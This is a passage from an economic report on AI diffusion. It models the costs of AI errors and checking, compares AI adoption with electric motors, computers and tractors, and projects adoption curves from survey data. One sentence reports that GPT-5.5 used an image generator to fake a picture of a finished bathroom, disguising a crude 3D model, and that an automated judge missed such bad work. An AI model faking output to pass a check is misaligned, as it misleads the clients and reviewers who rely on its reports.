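A job also includes work between the tasks. A claims handler has to notice that a police report is missing, decide whether it's worth chasing, and remember in March what the claimant said in January. Tests that supply a complete brief leave most of this work out. Learning on the job would help AI systems do it, but they won't gain that ability if capabilities plateau.

Errors also accumulate across steps. At 99 percent accuracy per step, the 20-step claim from the earlier example still goes wrong about 18 percent of the time, and the insurer has to pay to find and fix the mistakes.

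Suppose a handler costs $40 an hour and takes an hour per claim. AI does the claim for $6, and the handler spends 15 minutes checking it, which costs $10. The check catches every mistake, and the handler then redoes the faulty claims from scratch. The numbers are invented, though $6 is close to the $6.24 per benchmark task that Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page gives for that model at its most capable setting. (The lowest setting costs $1.42.)

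| Each step right | Whole claim right | AI and checking | Redoing faulty claims | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | $16 | $25.70 | $41.70 |
| 99% | 82% | $16 | $7.30 | $23.30 |
| 99.9% | 98% | $16 | $0.80 | $16.80 |

Using AI costs more than leaving the claim to the handler if the AI gets each step right 95 percent of the time, but it saves over 40 percent if that rate is 99 percent. In general, trying AI first saves money if running it and checking the result cost less than the worker's cost multiplied by the chance that the result is right.

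At 99.9 percent, most of the remaining cost is the check. The insurer would save money by dropping the check if an uncaught mistake cost less than about $545 on average. Mistakes on windshield claims might cost less than that, but mistakes on serious injury claims surely cost more. The share of work that gets automated therefore depends largely on how much a mistake costs, which would stay the same no matter how cheap AI became.

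By the same rule, a client who tried Fable 5 first on every RLI project would save about $32 per project, given its 15.8 percent success rate and the median price of $200. That is before paying for the model or for anyone to inspect the work. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. Most runs presumably cost less than the limit, but the client would save money only if the run and the inspection together averaged less than about $32.

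A client could do better by giving AI only the projects it was likely to complete, but the length of a project doesn't show which ones those are. On the RLI, success rates didn't fall as the time a professional needed went up. Current models can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A firm has to try AI on its own tasks to find out which ones AI can do, and these trials add to its costs.

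The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to check AI work, but it missed a lot of bad work. The judge had been tuned to agree with human judges about earlier models. It ranked the newer models correctly, but it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 percent for human judges, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a finished bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. Catching this required opening the 3D file and looking at it, which agents are still bad at.

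Checking a model's work is easier when the product is a document. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts who reviewed and used a model's output could finish GDPval tasks faster and more cheaply than experts working alone. This is the ordinary form of augmentation, and it doesn't require the model's output to be good enough on its own.

### Whether AI is cheaper than the worker

A task that AI can do well enough may still not be worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues (2024), summarized by Brookings, developed a way to assess this for computer vision, software that interprets images. They identified 414 tasks in the US economy that such software could take over. They asked people who do these tasks how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building one that accurate, and compared it with the wages employers paid for the task in 2022.

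A bakery might employ five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 percent of their work checking the quality of ingredients. Automating those checks would save 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or about $14,000 a year. A customized vision system cost far more than that. An industrial bakery with hundreds of bakers could spread the cost and might save money.

Across the economy, only 23 percent of the pay for vision tasks went to tasks worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. But if one provider served a whole industry at competitive prices, the share could reach 88 percent.

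Those prices are out of date, because Svanberg and colleagues assumed that somebody had to adapt a model to each use. In late 2026, a baker can photograph a bag of flour and ask a general model about it. General models are in effect the shared platform of the 88 percent scenario, at least for tasks where they are accurate enough without adaptation. They still wouldn't help Patel's biologist, who prepares slides in an unusual way. The remaining fixed costs are for connecting the model to the firm's systems and measuring how often it is wrong.

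The study found that costs have to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise steadily, because the remaining tasks are done in smaller firms, for lower wages or less often. If AI capabilities stalled but the price of running them kept falling by a constant percentage a year, more of the tasks AI can already do would probably become worth automating, gradually and over a long time.

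### Tasks and coordination

AI that can do individual tasks might not change how firms work. In November 2026 the economist Alex Imas and co-authors argued that AI has two thresholds to cross, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*. The first is competence at individual tasks such as writing, coding and mathematics. Crossing it gradually changes wages, prices and who does what, but leaves the structure of industries largely unchanged. The second is coordination within a firm. If AI agents could coordinate well enough with one another, employment, wages and market concentration might change abruptly.

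At our insurer, the first threshold would let each handler review files faster. The second would let AI agents take in a claim, order an inspection, negotiate with the repair shop and settle disagreements among themselves about what to pay. The company could then double its business without hiring many more people, and an insurer with ten employees could compete with one that has ten thousand.

Late-2026 systems have crossed the first threshold for many tasks. They probably haven't crossed the second outside areas like programming and mathematics, where large teams of agents already work together and software can check the results. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, ran projects with Fable 5.2 in which some agents acted as critics, fact-checkers and judges. EconoTimes reports that the agents found errors and proposed fixes but didn't assess whether the work as a whole was too long,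 repetitive or unappealing. Mollick had to make that judgment, and judgments like it are much of what a manager does.

If coordination depends mainly on the models, a plateau would prevent the abrupt change, but if it depends mainly on the software and routines around them, firms could still reach the threshold years into a plateau. Imas and co-authors may also overstate how sharp the threshold is. In the computer-vision study, the cost of automating single tasks already favors large firms and shared platforms, so an industry could become more concentrated even if no agents coordinate.

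### A range for reach

Reach includes work that AI only helps with, so poor results on complete projects lower the automation share more than they lower reach. Observed use gives a starting point of 0.14, or up to 0.28 if assistance is counted in full, but it leaves out other AI products and tasks people haven't yet tried. A reach below about 0.2 would be hard to defend for the systems of December 2026.

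The highest estimate comes from Korinek and colleagues, who assume a reach of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5 in their three scenarios for 2030. They place these figures at the low end, the middle and near the high end of the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The highest ratings counted tasks that needed software nobody had built in 2023, and companies have since built a lot of it. But 0.5 still seems too high. It would mean that AI could usefully take part in four-fifths of the work in cognitive occupations, which here include nurses, teachers and shop assistants, and much of their work is physical or face to face.

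A defensible range for the share of work current systems can do is 0.2 to 0.5, with about 0.3 as a reasonable middle value. Most of the uncertainty is about how much time AI must save, after its output is checked, for a task to count. The share is near 0.5 if saving a nurse five minutes of note-taking is enough, but probably closer to 0.3 or below if AI has to halve the time a task takes, including review. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the cost of connecting AI to small firms and unusual tasks.

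The share of work that AI could do alone is smaller. If the July success rate on freelance projects held for all cognitive work, AI could do 0.158 × 0.624, or about 0.10, of the economy's work alone. This estimate is crude because the RLI includes a lot of design and video work and the models have improved since July. With a reach of 0.3, it would imply an automation share of about a third, while Korinek and colleagues assume a half in their mildest scenario. They based their figure on how people use AI now, and people tend to give AI the parts of a project that it does well.

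## How long earlier general-purpose technologies took to spread

If people can use current AI on about 30 percent of paid work, the next step is to estimate how soon they will. The answer determines how fast the diffusion share rises, and that share is the main quantity that would still rise during a plateau. Economists often use the history of general-purpose technologies to make such estimates. People use these technologies across most of the economy, and the technologies improve over time and lead to further inventions. Electric motors and computers are standard examples. The farm tractor served a single industry, but economists have studied it closely enough to test explanations of why it spread when it did.

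The adoption figures below for motors come from *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), those for computers from *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), and those for tractors from *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001).

| Technology in the US | What the percentage counts | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | Factories' capacity for driving machinery | Under 5% in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919, 78% in 1929 |
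| Computers | Workers who use one at work | 25% in 1984, 37% in 1989, 46% in 1993, 56% in 2003 |
| Tractors | Farms that have one | 4% in 1920, 23% in 1940, 47% in 1950, 81% in 1969 |

The rows count different things, which greatly affects the figures. In 1940, only 23 percent of farms had a tractor, but tractors supplied about 65 percent of the pulling power on farms, partly because large farms had bought them first. The 65 percent is closer to the diffusion share, which is a share of work. The computer figure, by contrast, probably overstates the diffusion share, since someone who checked a stock list on a screen once a day counted as much as a programmer.

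The diffusion lag, the time between a technology becoming usable and becoming widespread, also depends on the starting date chosen. A motor probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, and counting from then, motors took 26 years to reach a quarter of capacity. Esposito and Zhang count from the Niagara transmission line of 1896, which halves the lag to 13 years.

### The S-shaped curve

Use of a new technology typically grows slowly, then fast, then levels off. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted this pattern to the spread of hybrid corn in a 1957 paper, using the logistic curve:

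share of adopters in year *t* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *K* is the ceiling at which adoption stops, *b* is the speed, and *t*₀ is the year when adoption reaches half of *K*. Adoption takes about 4.4/*b* years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling. Griliches found that both the speed and the ceiling were higher where farmers gained more by switching. Stokey (2018) reports a similar pattern for 12 industrial innovations, whose speed of adoption depended on how profitable they were and on the investment they needed relative to the assets of firms in the industry.

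According to Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, hybrid corn took between 4 and 12 years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption, depending on the place. That is unusually quick. They cite one study of 21 innovations that took 15 years and another of 265, most of which took between 15 and 30. Steam locomotives took 54. Hybrid corn was easier to adopt because farmers already bought seed every year, could try the new kind in one field, and had no machinery to scrap. Subscribing to an AI model is about as easy, but rebuilding a claims department around it is harder.

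In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 15 technologies took after their invention to come into use in 166 countries. The average was 45 years, though newer technologies arrived sooner. For AI this delay has nearly disappeared, because people in most countries can use a new model within days of its release. But arrival doesn't guarantee heavy use. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that differences in how intensively countries used new technologies explain much of the variation in their incomes in the twentieth century.

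### Factory electrification

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, and an engine breakdown could stop the whole factory.

Early adopters of electricity mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. This let the mill draw power from a dam upriver, but it didn't change how the mill made cloth. Other factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. Devine estimates that energy for machinery made up between 0.5 and 3 percent of production costs, so even a 25 percent saving was worth less than 1 percent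 of those costs.

The big gains came from putting a motor on every machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the belts had been, and extend a department without rehanging shafts. F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor who collected manufacturers' reports, wrote in 1901 that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 percent with the same workers, machinery and floor space. (The manufacturers had volunteered these figures at engineering meetings, so they may not be typical.)

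Most factories took another two decades to follow. In 1901, toolmakers generally didn't build machines that could take a motor directly, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models. Cheap electricity was also slow to arrive. In 1909, factories still generated their own power for 64 percent of their motor capacity. In 1919, utilities supplied 57 percent.

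*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes the delay in electrifying factories mainly to existing buildings. Old factories still worked, and replacing them wasn't profitable. Utilities found it easier to sell electric drive to firms that were building new plants. In 1962, one Maine shoe factory was still using an electric motor to turn its old shafts.

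An insurer that gives each claims handler an AI model but changes nothing else is in roughly the same position as the Taftville mill. Handlers read files faster, but the files still wait in the same queues for the same approvals.

David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in US manufacturing, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital, grew by under 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by over 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Electricity wasn't the only cause, since Ford's assembly methods spread in the same decade. Hourly industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were also 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, mainly because war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe. Expensive labor gave owners a reason to build the new kind of factory. According to figures Devine reproduces, manufacturing output rose 64 percent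 over the decade while total hours of work fell 5 percent.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

The economic historian Paul David made the electric motor a standard comparison for computing in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. The economist Robert Solow had observed in 1987 that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". US labor productivity growth then weakened, averaging only 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, 2.25 percentage points below its pace from 1950 to 1972, according to David's 2000 paper *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. Growth picked up from 1997, about 20 years after the first mass-market personal computers and even longer after large firms began using mainframes.

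Economists disagreed about the delay. Some thought the statistics missed what computers contributed. Others thought enthusiasts had oversold them. Daniel Sichel calculated that hardware and software were so small a part of the country's capital that they could add only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth from 1987 to 1993. David argued that firms needed decades to develop the skills, forms of organization and regulations that suited computers, as factories had with motors. Writing in January 2000, he conceded that the economy had yet to prove him right and that the recent pickup might be temporary. (It lasted until about 2004.)

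Part of the adjustment came through new firms, which had no old routines to give up. Esposito and Zhang calculate that firms founded in 1978 or later accounted for 42 percent of US payroll employment by 1998. If these firms alone had been able to organize around computers, more than half of payroll employees would still have worked at firms that had not done so in 1998.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how reorganization distorts productivity statistics. When a firm redesigns its procedures, it creates something that will be useful for years, as it does when it builds a warehouse. National accounts count the warehouse as output but mostly treat the redesign as a running cost. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, because people spend time on a redesign that isn't counted as output. Later it rises too high, because the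 new procedures help produce goods but aren't counted as capital.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For two years, ten of them redesign procedures instead. From the third year, all 100 are back in production, and the new procedures add four units a year, just enough to repay what the redesign cost. (The numbers are invented.)

| Year | Output counted | Redesign work, not counted | Inputs counted | Services of new procedures, not counted | Measured productivity | True productivity |
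|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 onward | 104 | 0 | 100 | 4 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

True productivity stays constant in this example, at (90 + 10)/100 during the redesign and 104/(100 + 4) afterwards. The measured figure drops by 10 percent and then climbs to 4 percent above the true one, so its graph is shaped like a J. A technology that raises true productivity would add its gains on top of this.

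In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) find a related problem with AI. Firms mostly rent AI through the cloud, and the rent can appear in the accounts as a running cost even when the AI does the same job as equipment a firm owns.

Given the J-curve, weak productivity figures can't show whether a technology has failed or is about to succeed, since a useless technology that people spend years trying to install would produce the same dip.

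Computers are poor evidence of how AI would spread if its capabilities stalled, because computers improved so much while they were spreading. An office that put off reorganizing until 1997 had far more powerful machines than earlier adopters had, as well as access to the commercial internet. The delay therefore includes both the time people needed to learn to use computers and the time engineers needed to make them worth using.

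### Farm tractors

Tractors offer a better chance of separating the two. Economic historians long thought US farmers had been slow to buy them. Sally Clarke estimated that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, there was another who should have owned one but didn't.

Manuelli and Seshadri argue that most farmers were right to wait to buy tractors. They modeled a farm sector in which farmers always choose the cheapest mix of tractors, horses, labor and land, and neither credit problems nor ignorance slows them down. Given the actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, the model closely reproduced the S-shaped rise in the number of tractors.

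With only wages fixed at their 1910 level, the model produced about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. Horses needed more labor than tractors did, so cheap labor favored horses. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled in the 1940s, when adoption sped up. With only tractor quality fixed at its 1910 level, the model produced too few tractors in every decade, especially after 1940.

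According to Olmstead and Rhode, tractors of the 1900s were huge and could plow but couldn't cultivate a field with crops growing in it. The Bull (1913) was small and agile, the Fordson (1917) was the first mass-produced model, and the Farmall (1924) was the first that could work between rows of growing plants. Rubber tires appeared in 1932, and within six years 95 percent of new tractors had them.

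A tractor that can't do every job on a farm is worth much less than one that can, because the farmer also has to keep horses, which have to be fed whether or not they work. In 1940, four-fifths of the farms with tractors still had horses or mules. An employer has a similar problem if AI can do three-fifths of a job but a person still has to be there to do the rest.

The model is less conclusive than its close fit suggests. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of its settings to match the stock of tractors in 1910 and 1960, and they adjusted farm productivity every year so that total output matched the actual figures. Only the path between those two dates therefore tests the model. Olmstead and Rhode add that a farmer with healthy horses had good reason to keep using them, so the number of tractors in use lagged behind the shift in what farmers would have bought if they were starting afresh.

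Still, the result is a careful version of Patel's claim that employers would adopt AI quickly if it could do the work. If employers behave as those farmers did, adoption during a plateau would depend mostly on AI getting cheaper or labor getting more expensive. Displacement might even slow further automation by lowering wages. If laid-off claims handlers competing for work pushed wages down, insurers would have less reason to automate the remaining jobs, just as farmers had less reason to buy tractors when wages collapsed in the 1930s.

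Once tractors spread, they replaced a lot of labor. Olmstead and Rhode cautiously estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving the work of 1.7 million people a year, equal to 27 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910.

### Would a frozen technology spread faster or stop short?

All three technologies improved as they spread, so their histories can't be applied directly to one that has stopped improving. Buyers of such a technology would have no reason to wait for a better version, but they would also have to accept its defects.

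The cost of buying too early can be large. Take a machine that costs $10,000 and loses 10 percent of its usefulness in a year, with interest at 5 percent. If the price of new machines doesn't change, it is worth $9,000 after a year, and using it for that year has cost 10,000 − 9,000/1.05, or about $1,430. If progress makes equivalent new machines 20 percent cheaper by then, the used one is worth only $7,200, and the year's use has cost about $3,140. An end to progress would cut the cost of use by more than half without any change in the machine. (These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the one in Manuelli and Seshadri's model.)

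Firms that rent AI don't own a machine that can lose value in this way, but their work adapting a model can still lose value. During a plateau, an insurer could switch to a cheaper, equally capable model and keep its procedures after some retesting.

The tractor after the Second World War is the closest example of a technology that spread after it had largely stopped improving. Olmstead and Rhode describe postwar design changes as mostly refinements, greater size and comforts for the driver. Yet the share of farms with a tractor rose from 34 percent in 1945 to 81 percent in 1969. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, it rose from 8 to 71 percent. The comparison with a stall in AI is imperfect because wages were rising and inventors were still producing cotton pickers and other harvesting machines that worked best with tractors. Many small farms also disappeared, which would have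 raised the percentage even if nobody had bought a tractor.

The alternating-current motor spread without a solution to its main defect, which was that it could run efficiently at only one speed. Westinghouse began selling the motor in 1892, and it was cheap and needed little attention. In 1901 many engineers thought the defect would have to be fixed before every machine could have its own motor. Instead, factories moved to specialized machines that each did one job over a narrow range of speeds. Devine can't tell whether cheap motors caused this specialization or merely benefited from it, but either way the motor's spread supports Mowshowitz's argument that people would develop new ways of working suited to what existing AI models can do.

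Other technologies have stopped well short of their technical potential. Nuclear power grew from under 4 percent of US electricity in 1971 to around 20 percent in 1990 and stayed there. Manuelli and Seshadri attribute the halt to cheaper oil and the cost of dealing with radioactive waste, a problem the industry never solved. The Gradient notes that London still employs Underground drivers, at nearly twice the national median pay, although the technology to replace at least part of their work has existed for decades. Better trains probably wouldn't change that, because the obstacle is largely political.

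How far a technology has developed when it stops improving seems to matter more than the fact that it stops. Farmers would have kept most of their horses if tractors had stopped improving in 1910, but would probably still have given most of them up if the improvements had stopped in 1945. *Scale versus scope in the diffusion of new technology* (2018) attributes the tractor's spread partly to a growing number of users and partly to its widening scope. A plateau would nearly stop the widening of scope, but the number of users would continue to grow. In programming, where agents can already finish large projects, AI may be near the tractor's 1945 stage. In jobs that require learning how a particular firm works, it looks more like the Fordson, which plowed well but left plenty of other work to horses.

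Whether faster adoption outweighs a lower ceiling also depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people now use AI for 5 percent of the work within its reach. If AI keeps improving, use takes 20 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of a ceiling of 0.9. If it stops improving, the same rise takes 10 years, but the ceiling is only 0.5.

| Years from now | Diffusion share if AI keeps improving | Diffusion share if AI freezes |
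|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 | 31% | 45% |
| 15 | 55% | 49% |
| 20 | 74% | 50% |

The frozen technology stays ahead for almost 14 years. The comparison leaves out growth in reach, which would favor the improving technology, and assumes that a freeze halves the time needed. If a freeze shortened that time only from 20 years to 16, the two diffusion shares would stay within about 2 percentage points of each other for the first decade. Even then, the frozen technology's much lower ceiling would have little visible effect until the 2040s.

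## How fast AI is spreading compared with earlier technologies

The last example assumed that people now use AI for 5 percent of the work it can do. Published adoption figures range from about 6 percent to nearly 90 percent, mostly because they measure different things. Some count the people who use AI, others count firms, and a few estimate how much work people do with it. Only these last estimates measure something close to the diffusion share.

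A single insurer could yield all three. Suppose 60 of its 100 claims handlers use a chatbot for four hours a week each, out of 4,000 hours that the whole department works. Pollsters who asked the handlers would report 60 percent adoption. The Census Bureau would count the entire insurer as an AI user. An economist who measured hours would report 6 percent. (The numbers are invented, but the real ones turn out to be similar.)

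| What the figure counts | Latest US figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 62% | May 2026 |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% | May 2026 |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 24% | October 2026 |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Working hours spent using generative AI | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 |

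Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, such as ChatGPT.

### Firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. The share that reported using AI rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent by October 2025, according to figures Esposito and Zhang collect. It was 17 percent in November 2025 and 24 percent in October 2026.

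The jump from 10 to 17 percent within weeks reflects a change in the question. The bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. A single correction factor cannot join the two series, because the new wording mattered more in some industries than in others. In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) found that when the question changed, reported use rose by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing.

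The bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Because of an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI. Businesses are still reporting their use of tools such as chatbots and forecasting software, not superintelligence as defined earlier. The 24 percent figure predates the change, so later figures may not be comparable with it.

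Counting firms also gives a shop with two employees the same weight as Walmart. According to Allen, about 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with at least 250 make up under 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts AI use around the end of 2025 at 18 percent of firms, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Willison's averages for firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 percent in February to 40.7 percent in October. If the employment-weighted figure rose similarly, it would now be a little over 40 percent.

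At the end of 2025, 57 percent of firms that used AI did so in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing.

Other sources report much higher use by firms. Ramp, a corporate spending company, counts a business as an adopter if it pays for an AI product during the month. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, puts Ramp's September figure at 55.9 percent. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cautions that payments leave out free tools and AI built into other software, so Ramp's higher figure must come largely from which businesses are in its sample. A Federal Reserve survey of executives in November 2025 found that 78 percent of the US workforce worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen treats that as an upper bound on the share with access to AI at work.

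International surveys also tend to reach executives and large organizations. Benaich cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, nearly nine in ten of whom said their organization regularly used AI somewhere. More than a third worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of the executives' firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

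### Workers and working hours

The most useful data on AI use at work come from a quarterly survey of about 5,000 US adults. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of workers who use generative AI for their job rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026. The quarterly series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) shows that the share barely moved until early 2025 and has since risen by about two and a half percentage points a quarter.

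Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports a little higher figure from Gallup for the second quarter of 2026, when 52 percent of workers used AI in their jobs but only 15 percent used it daily. People who call themselves users may rarely use it. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 30 percent of those who said they used AI at work hadn't done so in the previous week.

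Bick and colleagues estimate hours of AI use by asking workers how many days they used AI in the last week and how long they actively used it on those days. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that AI-assisted hours grew from 4.1 to 6.3 percent of all working hours between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Workers thought AI saved them 2.2 percent of their hours, up from 1.6 percent. Since 39 percent of workers used AI in a given week, the average weekly user spent roughly 16 percent of working time with it (6.3/39). Average hours per user stayed about flat, so most of the growth came from new users.

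Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". At least a fifth of workers use AI in four out of five occupations. But among people who do the same task, more than half use AI for it in fewer than 3 percent of tasks, and no task exceeds 70 percent. The highest rate, 61 percent, is for reading documents to gather technical information. This is encouraging for anyone who expects use to keep growing during a plateau, since many people don't yet use AI for tasks on which their colleagues do. (Some of them may have tried it and found that it didn't help.)

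Surveys of hours miss the work that AI agents do unattended. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Anthropic sells the agents and is far from a typical employer, but surveys will miss more work at other firms too if those firms delegate more to agents.

Records from AI companies capture some of that work. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) covers conversations with Claude and traffic from software that calls the model directly. It classifies what each conversation produced and now includes a survey of users. These records describe how Claude's customers use it, but they can't show what share of the country's work involves AI. Sorting chats into occupational tasks is also error-prone. Bick and colleagues compared their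 survey with published data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations, for instance, were classified as document editing, a category tied to occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers. A lawyer who has ChatGPT tidy up a contract is doing legal work, but the classifier usually has no information about the user's occupation.

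That weakens the case for the starting values that Korinek and colleagues chose for mid-2026. They took a reach of 0.14 from Claude records and set the diffusion share at 0.10, reasoning that firms that use AI do so on few tasks and only some of the time. Multiplied together, these values imply that people do 1.4 percent of the economy's work with AI. Workers report using AI for 6.3 percent of their hours, and even the time they think they save is more than 1.4 percent. Workers may exaggerate, and some of the time they spend using AI may be unproductive, but they would have to exaggerate more than fourfold to account for the difference. If reach is 0.3, as estimated earlier, 6.3 percent of hours implies a diffusion share of about 0.2. The diffusion share would be 0.3 at the low end of the range for reach and 0.13 at the high end.

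### Personal computers and the internet at the same age

Esposito and Zhang compare AI with earlier technologies by counting years from each one's first usable product. They start the count in 1977 for personal computers, 1995 for the commercial internet, and February 2019 for AI, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2. Both list the company micro1 as an affiliation, and Esposito also lists Northeastern University.

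By this measure, 45 percent of workers used AI after seven years. The internet was at 42 percent after six years, and computers took 16 years to reach 46 percent. AI is thus spreading among workers about as fast as the internet did and more than twice as fast as computers did. The questions about AI and computers are unusually comparable because Bick and colleagues copied the form of the government's earlier questions about computers.

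The result depends on the starting year, though. Esposito and Zhang also give dates for a breakthrough and a mass standard for each technology, and either could serve as the starting year.

| Clock starts at | AI: years to 45% of workers | Computers: years to 46% of workers | Computers took longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough (the image-recognition program AlexNet, 2012; the microprocessor, 1971) | 13.5 | 22 | 1.6 |
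| First usable product (GPT-2, 2019; the first mass-market PCs, 1977) | 7 | 16 | 2.2 |
| Mass standard (ChatGPT, 2022; the IBM PC, 1981) | 3.5 | 12 | 3.4 |

AI spread faster than computers in every row. Whether it spread faster than the internet depends on which start date is used for AI. Counting from ChatGPT's release, AI reached 45 percent in three and a half years, while the internet was at only 26 percent after five. That seems the fairer comparison, since GPT-2 could continue a paragraph plausibly but wasn't much use to an office worker, whereas people could send email and look things up on the internet of 1995.

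But starting to use AI takes much less commitment than starting to use a computer did. An employer who put computers on desks in 1984 had spent thousands of dollars on each and presumably meant people to use them. A worker today can start using AI in a minute, for free, and stop the next day. Since the comparison counts users rather than hours of use, it probably makes AI look more established than it is.

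### How long until AI does half the work it can do

Korinek and colleagues assume that the diffusion share will rise from 0.10 in mid-2026 to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 by the start of 2030 in their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, respectively. Their projections end then, so the dates below come from this report's own extrapolation of each curve to the point where AI is used for all the work it can do.

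Each curve is the same logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, with the ceiling *K* set to 1. Two points on it, three and a half years apart, determine the speed *b*:

*b* = (1/3.5) × ln[(0.9/0.1) × *d*₂₀₃₀/(1 − *d*₂₀₃₀)]

In the substantial scenario, *b* = ln(9 × 0.4/0.6)/3.5, or 0.51. Going from 10% to 50% takes ln(9)/*b*, or 4.3 years, and going from 50% to 90% takes another 4.3 years.

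| Scenario | Diffusion share in 2030 | Speed *b* | Half of reachable work | Nine-tenths | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.2 | 0.23 | Around 2036 | Around 2045 | 19 |
| Substantial | 0.4 | 0.51 | Late 2030 | 2035 | 9 |
| Extreme | 0.6 | 0.74 | Mid-2029 | 2032 | 6 |

Most innovations in the historical studies took 15 to 30 years to spread from 10 to 90 percent, so the pace in the modest scenario would be ordinary. The extreme scenario would require the whole US economy to adopt AI about as fast as the quicker farming districts adopted hybrid corn.

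The survey of working hours offers a rough check on these speeds. If reach is 0.3, the rise from 4.1 to 6.3 percent of hours means the diffusion share rose from about 0.14 to 0.21 in a year and a half. That gives a speed of about 0.35, between modest and substantial. If diffusion continued at that speed from 0.21, AI would be in use on half the reachable work by about 2030 and on nine-tenths by about 2036. The halfway date would be 2028 with a reach of 0.2 and 2032 with a reach of 0.5. The survey data cover only six quarters and rely on people's guesses about their own time, so they are weak evidence for a curve that runs into the 2030s, but they suggest that the modest scenario's dates are rather late.

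The ceiling of 1 is the weakest assumption. Suppose AI never did more than 70 percent of the work within its reach, but the substantial scenario's values for 2026 and 2030 stayed the same. The diffusion share would still reach one-half in early 2031, only a few months later than with a ceiling of 1, but it would never reach nine-tenths. Data from the next few years will therefore be of little help in predicting where adoption will end up.

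A plateau could make the dates earlier or later. Some of the recent growth surely came from more people trying AI because the models had improved, and losing that growth would push the dates back. But improvements also expand the work AI can do, and use starts at zero on the newly reachable work, which holds down the diffusion share. A plateau would remove that effect too, which would bring the dates forward.

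### What speeds adoption up

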